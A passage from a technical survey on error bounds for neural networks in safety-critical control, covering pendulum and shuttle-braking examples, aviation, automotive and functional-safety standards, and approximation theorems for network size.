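# Error bounds for neural networks in safety-critical control: what can be proved and where the guarantees stop

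## Where neural networks enter a control loop and what an error bound says

Control engineering is the design of devices, such as thermostats, cruise controls and aircraft flight computers, that measure a physical system and act on it so that it behaves as required. Engineers now put neural networks in these devices, mostly because a network is quick to evaluate and can approximate a function that nobody can write down or that takes too long to compute. The approximation is almost never exact, and an error bound is a statement of how far off it can be. Where a mistake could injure someone, the case for using the network depends largely on what the bound covers and whether anyone has proved it.

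### A pendulum and its controller

A rigid rod hangs from a motor and carries a weight at its free end. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, uses this pendulum as the standard test problem for control methods. Its motion follows

$$ml^2\ddot\theta + b\dot\theta + mgl\sin\theta = u$$

where $m$ is the mass, $l$ the length of the rod, $b$ the friction, $g$ gravity and $\theta$ the angle from hanging straight down. The pendulum is the plant, meaning the physical system under control, and the motor torque $u$ is its input. The state is the pair of angle and angular velocity. Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, define a state as a set of variables that summarises the past for the purpose of predicting the future: whoever knows the angle and the velocity gains nothing from knowing how the pendulum got there.

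A controller is a rule that turns the state into an input. One of Tedrake's examples, for a pendulum, is the torque $u = 2mgl\sin\theta$. Half of this torque cancels gravity and the other half acts like gravity pointing upwards, so the pendulum swings up and, with friction, settles upright. Once the controller runs, the torque changes the angle and the angle changes the torque, so plant and controller form a closed loop. Åström and Murray warn that simple cause-and-effect reasoning becomes circular here and that one has to analyse the loop as a whole. An error in the torque now also changes which states the pendulum visits later.

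With the motor off, the system is autonomous, which here means that its law of motion depends only on the state. An outside torque makes it non-autonomous, as would friction that changed with the time of day. Closing the loop with a fixed rule such as $2mgl\sin\theta$ makes the system autonomous again, because the torque is then a function of the state.

### Four jobs for a network

The most direct job is to model the plant. The network takes the state and the torque and returns the acceleration. The function that it should reproduce, here the pendulum equation or the measured behaviour of a real pendulum, is the reference function, and the network is a surrogate for it. Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, trained a group of networks in this role for a simulated inverted pendulum and for a small wheeled robot, and took the disagreement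 among the networks as a measure of how uncertain the model was. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, spell out why a bound on the model's error is useful. If the network $N$ is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, the true system moves exactly like the network plus an unknown push $d$ no larger than $\epsilon$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = N(x) + d, \qquad \|d\| \le \epsilon$$

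Any safety property that holds for every such push then holds for the real equations.

A network can also replace a slow controller. Model predictive control (MPC) repeatedly solves an optimisation problem over a short future horizon and applies only the first input of the solution, which takes a lot of computation for small hardware. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) trained a network to copy such a controller for a simulated chemical reactor. On a laptop, the average computation time fell from 20.73 to 0.59 milliseconds, and the longest from 85.79 to 1.85. The reference function here is the MPC's output, whether or not the MPC is a good controller.

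An operator surrogate takes a whole function as its input. For the pendulum, it might take the torque over the next ten seconds and return the angle over the same period. Song, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this the control-to-state map in *Error Estimates and Convergence Analysis for Learning Mechanism–AI Coupled Dynamical Systems*. Deep operator networks and Fourier neural operators are designed to learn such maps, and Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025) analyse both in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*. No finite list of numbers captures every possible torque signal, so an error bound must specify which signals it covers.

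The remaining use of neural networks is to supply evidence of safety. A Lyapunov function is a quantity, like energy, that falls along every path towards the desired state, and a barrier function separates the states that the system can reach from those it must avoid. *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning* (2025) trains networks as both. Such networks often have no reference function to approximate. A Lyapunov network, for example, has to satisfy an inequality at every state. A value function, however, has a correct answer, which is the best outcome that a controller can still achieve from each state. *Safety Meets Speed* (2025) approximates both the value function of an MPC and its gradient, so it has two errors to bound.

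### Lipschitz constants and smoothness

Most bounds depend on how sharply a function can change. The function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If $m = 1$ kg and $l = 1$ m, then $mgl$ is 9.81 newton metres (N m), the torque that holds the rod horizontal. The rule $2mgl\sin\theta$ then has a Lipschitz constant of 19.62 N m per radian, so a sensor error of 0.01 radian in the angle changes the torque by less than 0.2 N m.

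Local Lipschitz continuity also guarantees that a differential equation has exactly one solution from each starting point, at least for a while. Strässer, Worthmann and colleagues (2025) assume it for this reason in *An overview of Koopman-based control*. Without it, a surrogate might have no single trajectory to match.

Alsmeier and colleagues estimated two constants for their reactor. By these estimates, one time step multiplies the distance between two states by at most 1.11, and a change in the input shifts the next state by at most 0.05 times the size of that change. They allow the network an error of up to 0.05 mol per litre in the feed concentration, which shifts the next state by at most 0.0025. Numerical estimates can be too low, in which case the actual shift could exceed this bound.

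A function's smoothness is the number of continuous derivatives it has. The sine has infinitely many. But a real motor has a maximum torque, and cutting off $2mgl\sin\theta$ at that maximum puts a corner in the curve. The function is still continuous and its Lipschitz constant is no larger, but its slope jumps at the corner, so it has no continuous first derivative. MPC controllers have similar corners where a constraint starts to bind. A theorem that assumes a smooth reference function may therefore apply to the plant but not to the controller.

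### A small average error and a large error at one point

Suppose a network copies the torque rule and an engineer tests it at 10,000 angles spaced evenly around the circle. At 9,999 of them the network is wrong by 0.01 N m. At the last one it is wrong by 2 N m. The mean squared error is

$$\frac{9{,}999 \times 0.01^2 + 2^2}{10{,}000} \approx 0.0005$$

and its square root is about 0.022 N m, which looks excellent. The largest error is some ninety times that, a fifth of the torque that holds the rod horizontal. If the bad angle lay halfway between two test angles, the test would miss it altogether and report a largest error of 0.01.

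The harm the spike does depends on where it sits. A pendulum that swings through the spike quickly will hardly change course. A spike near the upright position is more serious, because a balancing controller keeps the pendulum there nearly all the time, while the test gave every angle the same weight. An error of 2 N m throughout that region would leave the pendulum resting about 12 degrees off vertical. An average error describes the network under the test distribution, but the closed loop produces a different distribution of states. A uniform bound, which limits the error at every point of a stated region, avoids this problem as long as the state stays inside the region.

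Trained networks can have a small average error and a much larger maximum error. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, fitted a network to a wavy function of one variable from 1,000 random samples. Its average absolute error was 0.0028 and its largest was 0.19, nearly seventy times as much. Alsmeier and colleagues report a case closer to control, a network that sets the thrust of a simulated drone weighing 9.81 newtons. On 10,000 validation points it reached an $R^2$ of 0.9999, so its root-mean-square error was about one hundredth of the spread of the outputs. Its largest error on the training data was 1.92 newtons, about a fifth of the drone's weight. They had designed the controller to tolerate errors of up to 3 newtons, so this error was acceptable, but nobody could have determined that from the $R^2$.

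Training can penalize large errors directly. Mathiesen and colleagues add a small multiple of the largest error in each batch of samples to the average error, and report that this greatly reduces the number of samples needed. This penalty still covers only finitely many points. The 2 N m spike would have to climb at more than 6,000 N m per radian to fit between two neighbouring test angles, while the true rule's slope is at most 19.62 N m per radian. A proved limit on the network's steepness would exclude the spike, which tests alone cannot do.

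### Where the error comes from

In control papers, "approximation error" usually means the whole distance between the surrogate's output and the reference function's output at the same input. Learning theorists use the term for only one part of that distance, which is better called representation error. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu et al., 2026) separates three parts of the error using the risk $\mathcal L$ (the expected loss over the distribution of inputs) and the empirical risk $\widehat{\mathcal L}$ (the average loss on the training samples).

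Representation error comes from what the architecture cannot express. It is the gap between the lowest risk that any network of the architecture achieves and the lowest risk possible. For example, a small network with ReLU activations produces a line with a few corners, and no choice of weights turns that into a sine curve.

Data error arises because samples are finite, and many functions can pass through the same thousand points but differ between them. Jiao and colleagues measure this error by the largest difference between $\mathcal L$ and $\widehat{\mathcal L}$ over all networks with the given architecture.

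Training error is the gap between the empirical risk of the trained network and the lowest achievable empirical risk. Song and colleagues stress that running more training steps does not by itself show that this gap closes. Alsmeier and colleagues prove that for any finite dataset, some network fits it as closely as desired, but they assume that training finds such a network.

The three parts combine in a few lines. Write $\hat\phi$ for the trained network and $\phi$ for any other network of the same architecture. Then

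$$\mathcal L(\hat\phi) \le \widehat{\mathcal L}(\hat\phi) + E_{\text{data}} \le \widehat{\mathcal L}(\phi) + E_{\text{train}} + E_{\text{data}} \le \mathcal L(\phi) + E_{\text{train}} + 2E_{\text{data}}$$

Data error enters twice because the argument passes from the true risk to the empirical risk and back. Choosing the best available $\phi$ brings in the representation error. Every quantity in the chain is an expected loss, so the sum bounds an average error and would not rule out the spike in the pendulum example.

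Learning theory takes the reference function as the truth, so this account leaves out the fourth part, plant mismatch. If the real weight is 5 per cent heavier than the data sheet says, a network that copies the pendulum equation perfectly is still wrong by 0.49 N m when the rod is horizontal. Friction that the equation leaves out adds to this error. More training data from the same equation will not help. In their reactor example, Alsmeier and colleagues allow 0.001 per step for disturbances of this kind, in addition to the 0.0025 that the network may cause. Wang and colleagues state explicitly that their safety guarantee holds if the real model error stays inside an assumed set. They size that set from the disagreement among their networks, which they call a heuristic measure. It can understate the error, because networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong.

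Measurements from the real plant, used as the reference, reduce the mismatch. They do not remove it, since sensors are noisy and machines wear.

### Three statements that go by the name of "bound"

The weakest kind of error bound guarantees only that *some* network has error at most $\epsilon$ everywhere in the region. Universal approximation theorems have this form. They show that an architecture can express such a network, but the deployed network may be a different one. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) cites such a theorem as a reason to use networks, then turns to formal verification because training uses finitely many samples and stability has to hold over the whole domain.

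*Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) argues that a maximum error $\bar e$ exists because, on a closed and bounded region, a network with continuous activations has bounded outputs and the MPC's outputs are bounded too. This is correct and applies to the actual network, but it would also be correct for a network with random weights. An engineer cannot compare $\bar e$ with a safety margin until someone supplies a number for it.

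A certified bound names the network, the region and the number, and rests on a sound computation. Mathiesen and colleagues use the form

$$\forall x \in \mathcal X:\ \|f(x) - N(x)\| \le \epsilon$$

where $f$ is the reference function, $\mathcal X$ the region, and the distance is the largest error in any single component of the output. One state in $\mathcal X$ with a larger error refutes it. Outside $\mathcal X$ it is silent, and plant mismatch stays out of it as long as $f$ is an equation.

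A probabilistic bound guarantees that, for a state drawn from a distribution $D$, the network's error is at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and a controller that acts twenty times a second, the error can exceed $\epsilon$ an average of 72 times an hour, even if the states in operation follow $D$ exactly. These violations may also cluster, since a pendulum in a region where the error is too large will probably still be there a twentieth of a second later.

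The meaning of a probabilistic error bound depends on what is random. *Neural Barriers* (2026) bounds the error of a learned disturbance term with probability at least $1-\alpha$, because two successive state predictions are both accurate with that probability. Song and colleagues bound the excess cost of the learned solution, a single number for the whole trajectory, and the randomness comes from the draw of the training observations. *Safety Meets Speed* states that there exists a policy whose expected single-step errors stay below a limit with probability $1-\delta$. This result establishes only that such a policy exists, and it bounds an average error without limiting the error at the worst state.

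## Setting the requirement: what safety assurance asks of a learned component

Whether an error bound is small enough depends on what the error could cause. Safety engineers therefore begin with a hazard (a potential source of harm) and work backwards to the largest error the system can tolerate. Standards then limit how often the error may exceed that limit.

### From a collision to a tolerance

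A driverless shuttle travels at up to 20 m/s (72 km/h) and must stop before it reaches an obstacle. A network on board predicts the deceleration that full braking will produce. From this prediction the controller works out the stopping distance, adds a margin of 5 m, and brakes fully once the obstacle is that close. At speed $v$ and predicted deceleration $a$, the stopping distance is

$$D = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

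With $v = 20$ m/s and $a = 5$ m/s², $D$ is 40 m, so the shuttle starts to brake 45 m from the obstacle.

The network cannot have the whole 5 m to itself. The distance sensor may be wrong by 1 m, and the brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond, during which the shuttle covers another 2 m. This leaves $m = 2$ m. If the real deceleration is only $a - \epsilon$, the shuttle still stops in time as long as

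$$\frac{v^2}{2(a-\epsilon)} \le D + m, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \epsilon \le \frac{a\,m}{D+m} = \frac{5 \times 2}{42} \approx 0.238 \text{ m/s}^2$$

The network may therefore overstate the deceleration by just under 5 per cent. Rounded down for safety, the tolerance is 0.23 m/s².

### What the requirement has to name

The tolerance of 0.23 applies to a predicted deceleration. If the network predicted the stopping distance instead, the tolerance would be 2 m. In both cases only one direction of error is dangerous, because underestimating the braking only makes the shuttle stop early.

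*Overestimation learning with guarantees* (Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe, 2021) describes how to train networks that never fall below the reference function, and gives braking distance as an application. The method assumes that the reference function never decreases when an input increases. If the input region is divided into boxes, the function's largest value in each box is then at the upper corner. A network that also never decreases, and already reaches that value at the lower corner, cannot fall below the reference function anywhere in the box. For the shuttle, with a box from 19 to 20 m/s, the network must output at least 40 m at 19 m/s, where the true distance is 36.1 m. Boxes of 0.1 m/s cut the excess to 0.4 m, but each added input multiplies the number of boxes in a regular grid. The assumption can also fail, because some brakes are weak both when cold and when overheated, so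 the stopping distance first falls and then rises with temperature.

The choice of norm, the rule for condensing many errors into one number, matters just as much. Suppose the real shuttle brakes at 3 m/s² instead of the predicted 5 in a band of speeds 2 m/s wide, and the network is exact everywhere else. Averaged over all speeds from 0 to 20 m/s, its error is 0.2 m/s², which is within the tolerance. The shuttle travels 0.27 m further than predicted if the band runs from 0 to 2 m/s, but 5.1 m further, more than the full 5 m margin, if it runs from 18 to 20 m/s. A uniform bound of 0.23 m/s² excludes both cases, although the first is harmless. An engineer who needs a less strict requirement could weight the error $e(v)$ by speed, since the extra distance is roughly $\int v\,e(v)\,dv / a^2$.

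The tolerance also changes with the region. At 25 m/s it is only 0.12 m/s², because the stopping distance is longer and the delay uses up more of the margin. On a wet road, where the correct prediction might be 2.5 m/s², it falls to 0.06 m/s² at 20 m/s. A 2 per cent downhill slope reduces the deceleration by 0.2 m/s², so if the network has no input for slope, the slope alone uses up nearly the whole tolerance. The shuttle's operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions it is designed for, would therefore have to specify road surface and slope as well as speed.

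Many plant models predict a single time step, which makes the time horizon easy to overlook. With a step of 0.05 seconds, an error of 0.238 m/s² changes the predicted speed by only 0.012 m/s per step, but the stop takes 80 steps. If the error has the same sign at every step, the shuttle is still moving at almost 1 m/s when the model predicts that it has stopped.

The network may differ from the real shuttle by at most 0.23 m/s². Suppose engineers train the network on a simulator and establish that the simulator is within 0.15 m/s² of the real shuttle. That leaves 0.08 m/s² for the network's error against the simulator, so a certified bound of 0.1 m/s² against the simulator's equations would be too large, even though it is less than half of 0.23 m/s².

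A complete requirement for the shuttle might read as follows. Until the shuttle stops, the network's predicted deceleration must never exceed the actual deceleration by more than 0.23 m/s², at any speed from 0 to 20 m/s, on a dry, level road, with any load up to the rated maximum.

### How often a dangerous failure may occur

Civil aviation has the strictest and best-known figure. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certification specifications for large aeroplanes (CS-25) classify failure conditions as "catastrophic" if they would kill many people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Under the accompanying guidance, AMC 25.1309, each must have an average probability of the order of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour or less, about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. No single failure may cause a catastrophic condition. The limit is $10^{-7}$ for "hazardous" conditions and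 $10^{-5}$ for "major" ones. According to the guidance, regulators derived $10^{-9}$ from the historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, about a tenth of which were caused by system failures. That gives $10^{-7}$ per hour for all system failures together, which they divided among an assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). A safety function that is needed no more than once a year, such as closing a valve to prevent a tank from overflowing, has a target for the probability that it fails when needed. Functions that are needed more often, or all the time, have a target failure rate per hour.

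| Level | Average probability of dangerous failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

For cars, engineers who follow ISO 26262 rate each hazardous event by the severity of the harm, the time the car spends in the relevant situation, and the driver's chance of controlling the event. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. The target rate for random hardware failures that violate a safety goal is below $10^{-8}$ per hour at ASIL D and below $10^{-7}$ per hour at ASIL B and C. ASIL A has no such target.

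An engineer cannot simply apply these rates to a neural network, because they were made for hardware that wears out or breaks at random. For software, the standards set no failure rate and instead prescribe more rigorous development and verification at higher levels. A faulty line of code causes systematic failures. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, identical in text to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), follows IEC 61508 in defining a systematic failure as one with a deterministic cause that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or the like can remove. Approximation error fits this definition because the shuttle's network makes the same mistake every time it receives the same speed and load.

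To give the network a failure rate, someone has to count how often the shuttle meets inputs at which the network is wrong. Suppose the shuttle makes one emergency stop per 100 hours and the operator borrows the ASIL D figure of $10^{-8}$ per hour. The network may then exceed its tolerance in at most one emergency stop in a million, and demonstrating this by testing would take millions of representative stops. TR 5469 describes extending failure rates in this way, from random hardware faults to the operating environment, as relatively novel. If a certified bound is below the tolerance, the error never exceeds the tolerance inside the region the bound covers. The $10^{-8}$ per hour then has to cover only the occasions when the shuttle leaves that region or another assumption of the proof is false.

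### Aviation: a generalisation bound, but on the average

EASA makes the most specific request for a bound in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024). The paper lists objectives for the applicant, the company seeking approval, and anticipated means of meeting them. It covers only networks whose weights stay fixed in service. The applicant defines acceptable levels of stability and robustness, so the shuttle's maker, not the regulator, would have to set the 0.23 m/s² figure.

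One objective is to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds". The generalisation gap $G$ is the difference between the network's error on the training data and its expected error in operation. A bound on it has the form

$$P(G < \varepsilon) > 1 - \delta$$

where the probability is over the draw of the training data. EASA's example is

$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(2n/d) + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with $n$ the number of training samples and $d$ the VC-dimension, which is the largest number of points that the family of models can sort into two classes in every possible way. Take $d = 10{,}000$, a million samples and $\delta = 0.001$. The formula gives 0.23. Even if the network met its tolerance in every training sample, the bound would allow it to fail in 23 per cent of cases in operation. To reach one in a million, the formula needs about $3 \times 10^{17}$ samples.

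EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks, and Gauffriau and colleagues call them very pessimistic compared with observed performance. As an alternative, EASA suggests bounds from a large separate test set, which do not depend on the model's complexity. Another objective requires the applicant to check whichever bound it proposed against test data.

Both errors in $G$ are averages, so the gap can be small even if the dangerous error between 18 and 20 m/s is present. The applicant can come closer to the shuttle's requirement by measuring the share of stops in which the network exceeds its tolerance, but that share still depends on the distribution of the data. A certified bound would remove this dependence, but EASA does not require one. It calls formal methods promising for showing robustness in adverse conditions, but notes that they appear limited to local evaluations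 in the current state of research.

EASA is more demanding about the operating domain. The applicant must verify that the trained model is stable under disturbances such as sensor noise across the whole operational design domain (ODD), including singular points and edge cases, and must also test inputs from outside the training distribution.

EASA also says that test data should ideally be real, but it makes an exception for surrogates, whose test sets may come entirely from a high-fidelity model. Such a test doesn't measure the mismatch between that model and the real plant. Converting the trained network to on-board software adds a further error, for example when engineers round the weights to save memory. For this error, EASA does ask for a tolerance on the difference between the outputs of the trained network and those of the version that runs on the aircraft.

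None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed specifications for AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, and Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The specifications respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. Comments on the specifications closed in March 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had not yet responded to the comments in September, and a second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, was still to come. Proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human present, and EASA took comments on it until 12 August. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) recommends that authorities ask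 how an applicant has verified generalisation and robustness, but it sets no numerical limit. EASA has also published the final report of MLEAP, a two-year research project to find concrete means of compliance. Issue 02 refers to this project for refinements to its objectives on generalisation bounds.

The industry standard for aeronautical systems that contain machine learning is late. A joint committee of EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, and the engineering society SAE International has worked on machine learning since 2019. Its main document, ED-324/ARP6983, covers the development and assurance of these systems. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish it in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft due on 31 December, with supporting material on use cases and reinforcement learning to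 follow by mid-2027. Applicants cannot cite the standard as grounds for accepting a particular type of bound until the final text appears.

### Cars and industrial machinery: thresholds without a prescribed bound

For road vehicles, the counterpart is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It is meant to help manufacturers argue for the "absence of unreasonable risk", and it covers harm from inadequate outputs of an AI component as well as from faults. It focuses on machine learning in general and omits the details of particular methods such as deep networks. The contents list of the final draft includes clauses on defining the input space, designing metrics and thresholds, requirements for managing uncertainty, and the role of quantitative targets beside qualitative arguments. An approximation-error bound could fit under several of these headings, but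 neither the list nor the published scope mentions one. The document is a publicly available specification, a form ISO uses for early guidance, and ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

TR 5469 is broader and more cautious. Mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it, so the report sorts AI components into three classes by how far an engineer can show that they have the necessary safety properties. Existing standards suffice for Class I, Class II needs additional verification methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. According to TR 5469, deep learning models are more likely to fall in Class II or III, partly because their parameters are often too complex for anyone to analyse. Certifying a bound on a small control network's output is a natural candidate for an additional Class II method, since it does not require anyone to understand the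 network's weights.

The report's acceptance criteria can include limits on estimated uncertainty, but such a limit counts only as part of a larger argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, for instance because it is as low as reasonably practicable. The report treats generalisation mainly as a problem of changing conditions. After deployment, seasonal changes or a new sensor can move the inputs away from the training data, which increases the error even though the network has not changed.

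It also discusses a technical "supervisor" that checks the decisions of an AI system. In the shuttle, a conventional emergency brake could always assume a deceleration of 4 m/s² and start braking 50 m before any obstacle, plus the allowance for the sensor and the delay. If 4 m/s² is the worst case, the network's error can no longer cause a collision and only affects comfort and punctuality. However, the shuttle would brake earlier than it usually needs to.

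TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page, the first part of its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect an AI system, and for AI tools used in development. The third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, covers application examples and was a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026.

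### Questions for any bound

- Which output does the bound limit, in which units, and in which direction?
- Does it hold at every point, on average or with some probability, and if with a probability, what is random?
- On which region does it hold, and how will anyone notice that the system has left it?
- Does it cover one time step or the whole manoeuvre?
- What is the reference function, and how far is that function from the plant?
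- Does it apply to the network that runs on the device, after rounding and conversion?
- Which assumptions does it rest on, and how often may they be false?
- Is the number smaller than the tolerance that the hazard allows?

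## What approximation theorems promise before training

A tolerance such as the shuttle's 0.23 m/s² is useful only if some network can meet it. Approximation theory can often determine whether one can before anyone collects data. Its theorems cover representation error but not data error or training error. Results on how many samples a learner needs show how much this omission matters.

### The universal approximation theorem

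George Cybenko proved the best-known version in 1989, for networks with one hidden layer and a sigmoidal activation, an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends. In 1993 Moshe Leshno and colleagues found the exact condition on the activation. Let $\sigma$ be a continuous function of one variable. Then $\sigma$ is not a polynomial if and only if, for every number of inputs $d$, every compact (closed and bounded) region $K \subset \mathbb R^d$, every continuous $f: K \to \mathbb R$ and every $\epsilon > 0$, there exist a number of neurons $n$ and weights $a_i, w_i, b_i$ such that

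$$\max_{x \in K}\ \Big|\, f(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i) \Big| < \epsilon$$

A polynomial $\sigma$ fails because adding neurons can't raise the degree of the sum above that of $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is a cubic, the sum is at most a cubic, which can't follow several periods of a sine. But a sigmoid with large weights is nearly a step, and enough small steps can follow any continuous curve.

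The bound is uniform, as the shuttle requires. However, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists for each choice of function and tolerance. It gives no formula for $n$ and no procedure for finding the weights.

For the pendulum's torque rule $2mgl\sin\theta$, we can construct an approximating network by hand. We divide the circle from $-\pi$ to $\pi$ into 99 equal intervals and join the points on the curve at their ends with straight lines. On an interval of length $h$, the line differs from the curve by at most $h^2/8$ times the largest second derivative, here 19.62, so the error is at most 0.0099 N m. A ReLU network with 99 hidden neurons, one for the start of each interval, produces exactly these lines. With all its weights set to zero, the same architecture has an error of up to 19.62 N m. Training can end at any of many weight settings, and the theorem does not determine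 which.

The guarantee also depends on the region being compact. If the software counts full turns, $\theta$ can exceed $\pi$. Beyond its last corner, a ReLU network continues in a straight line while the sine keeps oscillating, so at some angle the error reaches at least 19.62 N m.

Newer theorems extend the result to more architectures, with the same limits. Chen, He and Tai (2026), in *Neural Flow Operators Can Approximate Any Operator*, prove it for networks that work like differential equations, again on a compact set and without specifying the network size. Lanthaler, Mishra and Karniadakis (2022), in *Error Estimates for DeepONets*, point out that universality for operator surrogates gives no explicit information on how large the network must be.

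### How large the network has to be

To get a formula for the size, one has to assume more about $f$ than continuity. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, considered functions on the cube $[0,1]^d$ whose derivatives up to order $n$ are all at most 1 in size. He constructed a single ReLU architecture that, with suitable weights, comes within $\epsilon$ of any such function everywhere, using at most

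$$c\,\epsilon^{-d/n}\,\big(\ln(1/\epsilon) + 1\big)$$

weights, where $c$ depends on $d$ and $n$. The construction lays a grid over the cube, takes a Taylor polynomial at each grid point and blends the polynomials together. ReLU networks cannot multiply exactly, so the network obtains products from squares, through $xy = \frac12\big((x+y)^2 - x^2 - y^2\big)$, and squares from a triangle-shaped function that it applies repeatedly. Nine applications give $x^2$ on $[0,1]$ to within one millionth.

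For a function with four inputs and two derivatives, the main term is $\epsilon^{-2}$, so a network that is ten times as accurate needs about a hundred times as many weights.

Lower bounds show that much of this growth is unavoidable. If the weights depend continuously on $f$, any architecture that approximates every function in the class to within $\epsilon$ needs at least a constant times $\epsilon^{-d/n}$ weights. Without that condition, Yarotsky proves a lower bound of order $\epsilon^{-d/(2n)}$. If only a Lipschitz constant of $f$ is known, then $n = 1$, and with six inputs and an error of 0.01 the two lower bounds are $10^{12}$ and $10^6$ weights, each times a constant.

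The table gives $\epsilon^{-d/n}$ for $\epsilon = 0.01$. It leaves out the constant and the logarithm, so the entries show how network size grows but can't be used to choose the size of a network.

| Inputs $d$ | Example of such a state | $n=1$ (Lipschitz only) | $n=2$ | $n=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | pendulum | $10^4$ | $10^2$ | $10$ |
| 4 | pendulum on a cart | $10^8$ | $10^4$ | $10^2$ |
| 6 | drone in a vertical plane | $10^{12}$ | $10^6$ | $10^3$ |
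| 12 | drone in space | $10^{24}$ | $10^{12}$ | $10^6$ |

A continuous MPC controller with corners belongs in the first column even if its plant belongs in the last, so the controller may be much harder to approximate than the plant's dynamics.

The growth with $d$ is called the "curse of dimensionality". According to *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025), it comes from the class of functions, so it applies to every approximation method and can be avoided only by changing the class or assuming further structure. Such structure is common in engineering. Suppose a function of twelve inputs is a sum of six functions of two inputs each, all with two derivatives. Six small networks can then approximate one function each, with a sixth of the total error of 0.01 allowed for each, and the main term falls from $10^{12}$ to $6 \times 600 = 3{,}600$. A single function can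 also be far easier to approximate than its class as a whole, as the torque rule with its 99 neurons shows.

Some controllers use a network's gradient as well as its value, and approximating both requires a larger network. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU neural networks in $W^{s,p}$ norms* (2019) gives a lower bound of order $\epsilon^{-d/(2(n-1))}$ on the number of weights needed to match both to within $\epsilon$ everywhere, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $n$ is the number of derivatives the target function is assumed to have. For four inputs, two derivatives and an error of 0.01, this is $10^4$ weights, ignoring constant factors, compared with $10^2$ from Yarotsky's bound for the value alone.

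#### Barron's dimension-free rate

In 1993 Andrew Barron found a large class of functions for which the exponent does not depend on $d$. As Voigtlaender (2022), in *$L^p$ sampling numbers for the Fourier-analytic Barron space*, defines it, the class contains every function that is a superposition of waves,

$$f(x) = \int F(\xi)\, e^{2\pi i \langle x, \xi\rangle}\, d\xi, \qquad C_f = \int |F(\xi)|\,(1+|\xi|)\, d\xi < \infty$$

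so high frequencies must carry little weight. For every $n$ there is a network with one hidden layer of $n$ sigmoidal neurons whose root-mean-square error is at most a constant times $C_f/\sqrt n$. Four times as many neurons halve this bound, whether the function has two inputs or twenty.

The number of neurons needed for a given error can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs, because it depends on $C_f$. If $C_f$ doubles with each added input, the number of neurons quadruples each time. A finite $C_f$ also requires $f$ to have continuous first derivatives, so the bound does not cover a torque rule with a cut-off at the motor's limit.

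Barron's result bounds an average error, but existence results can also bound the uniform error. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, review a related class of functions, built from ReLU neurons, that networks with about $N$ parameters can approximate with a uniform error of order $N^{-1/2 - 3/(2d)}$. The class includes some functions with corners, such as a single ReLU neuron.

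#### Weights and bits

The number of weights is not always a fair measure of size. Mao and Xu give the extreme example

$$\theta_1 \cos\big(\theta_2 \cos \lfloor \theta_3 x \rfloor\big)$$

where the brackets round down to a whole number. By adjusting its three parameters one can bring this formula as close as one likes to any continuous function on $[0,1]$. The parameters then need an enormous number of digits, and the digits hold the description of the function.

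Mao and Xu therefore count the bits needed to store an approximation. For functions of $d$ inputs with $r$ derivatives, the best possible worst-case error with $m$ bits, measured in the mean-square sense, is of order $m^{-r/d}$, whatever the method. With twelve inputs, two derivatives and a mean-square tolerance of 0.01, that is $10^{12}$ bits, or 125 gigabytes, up to a constant factor. Some deep ReLU networks appear to do better, with an error of order $N^{-2r/d}$ in the number of parameters $N$, but they need more digits per parameter, and the advantage disappears once those bits are counted. An embedded controller that stores 16 bits per weight cannot store the extra digits.

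### From a network that exists to one that can be learned

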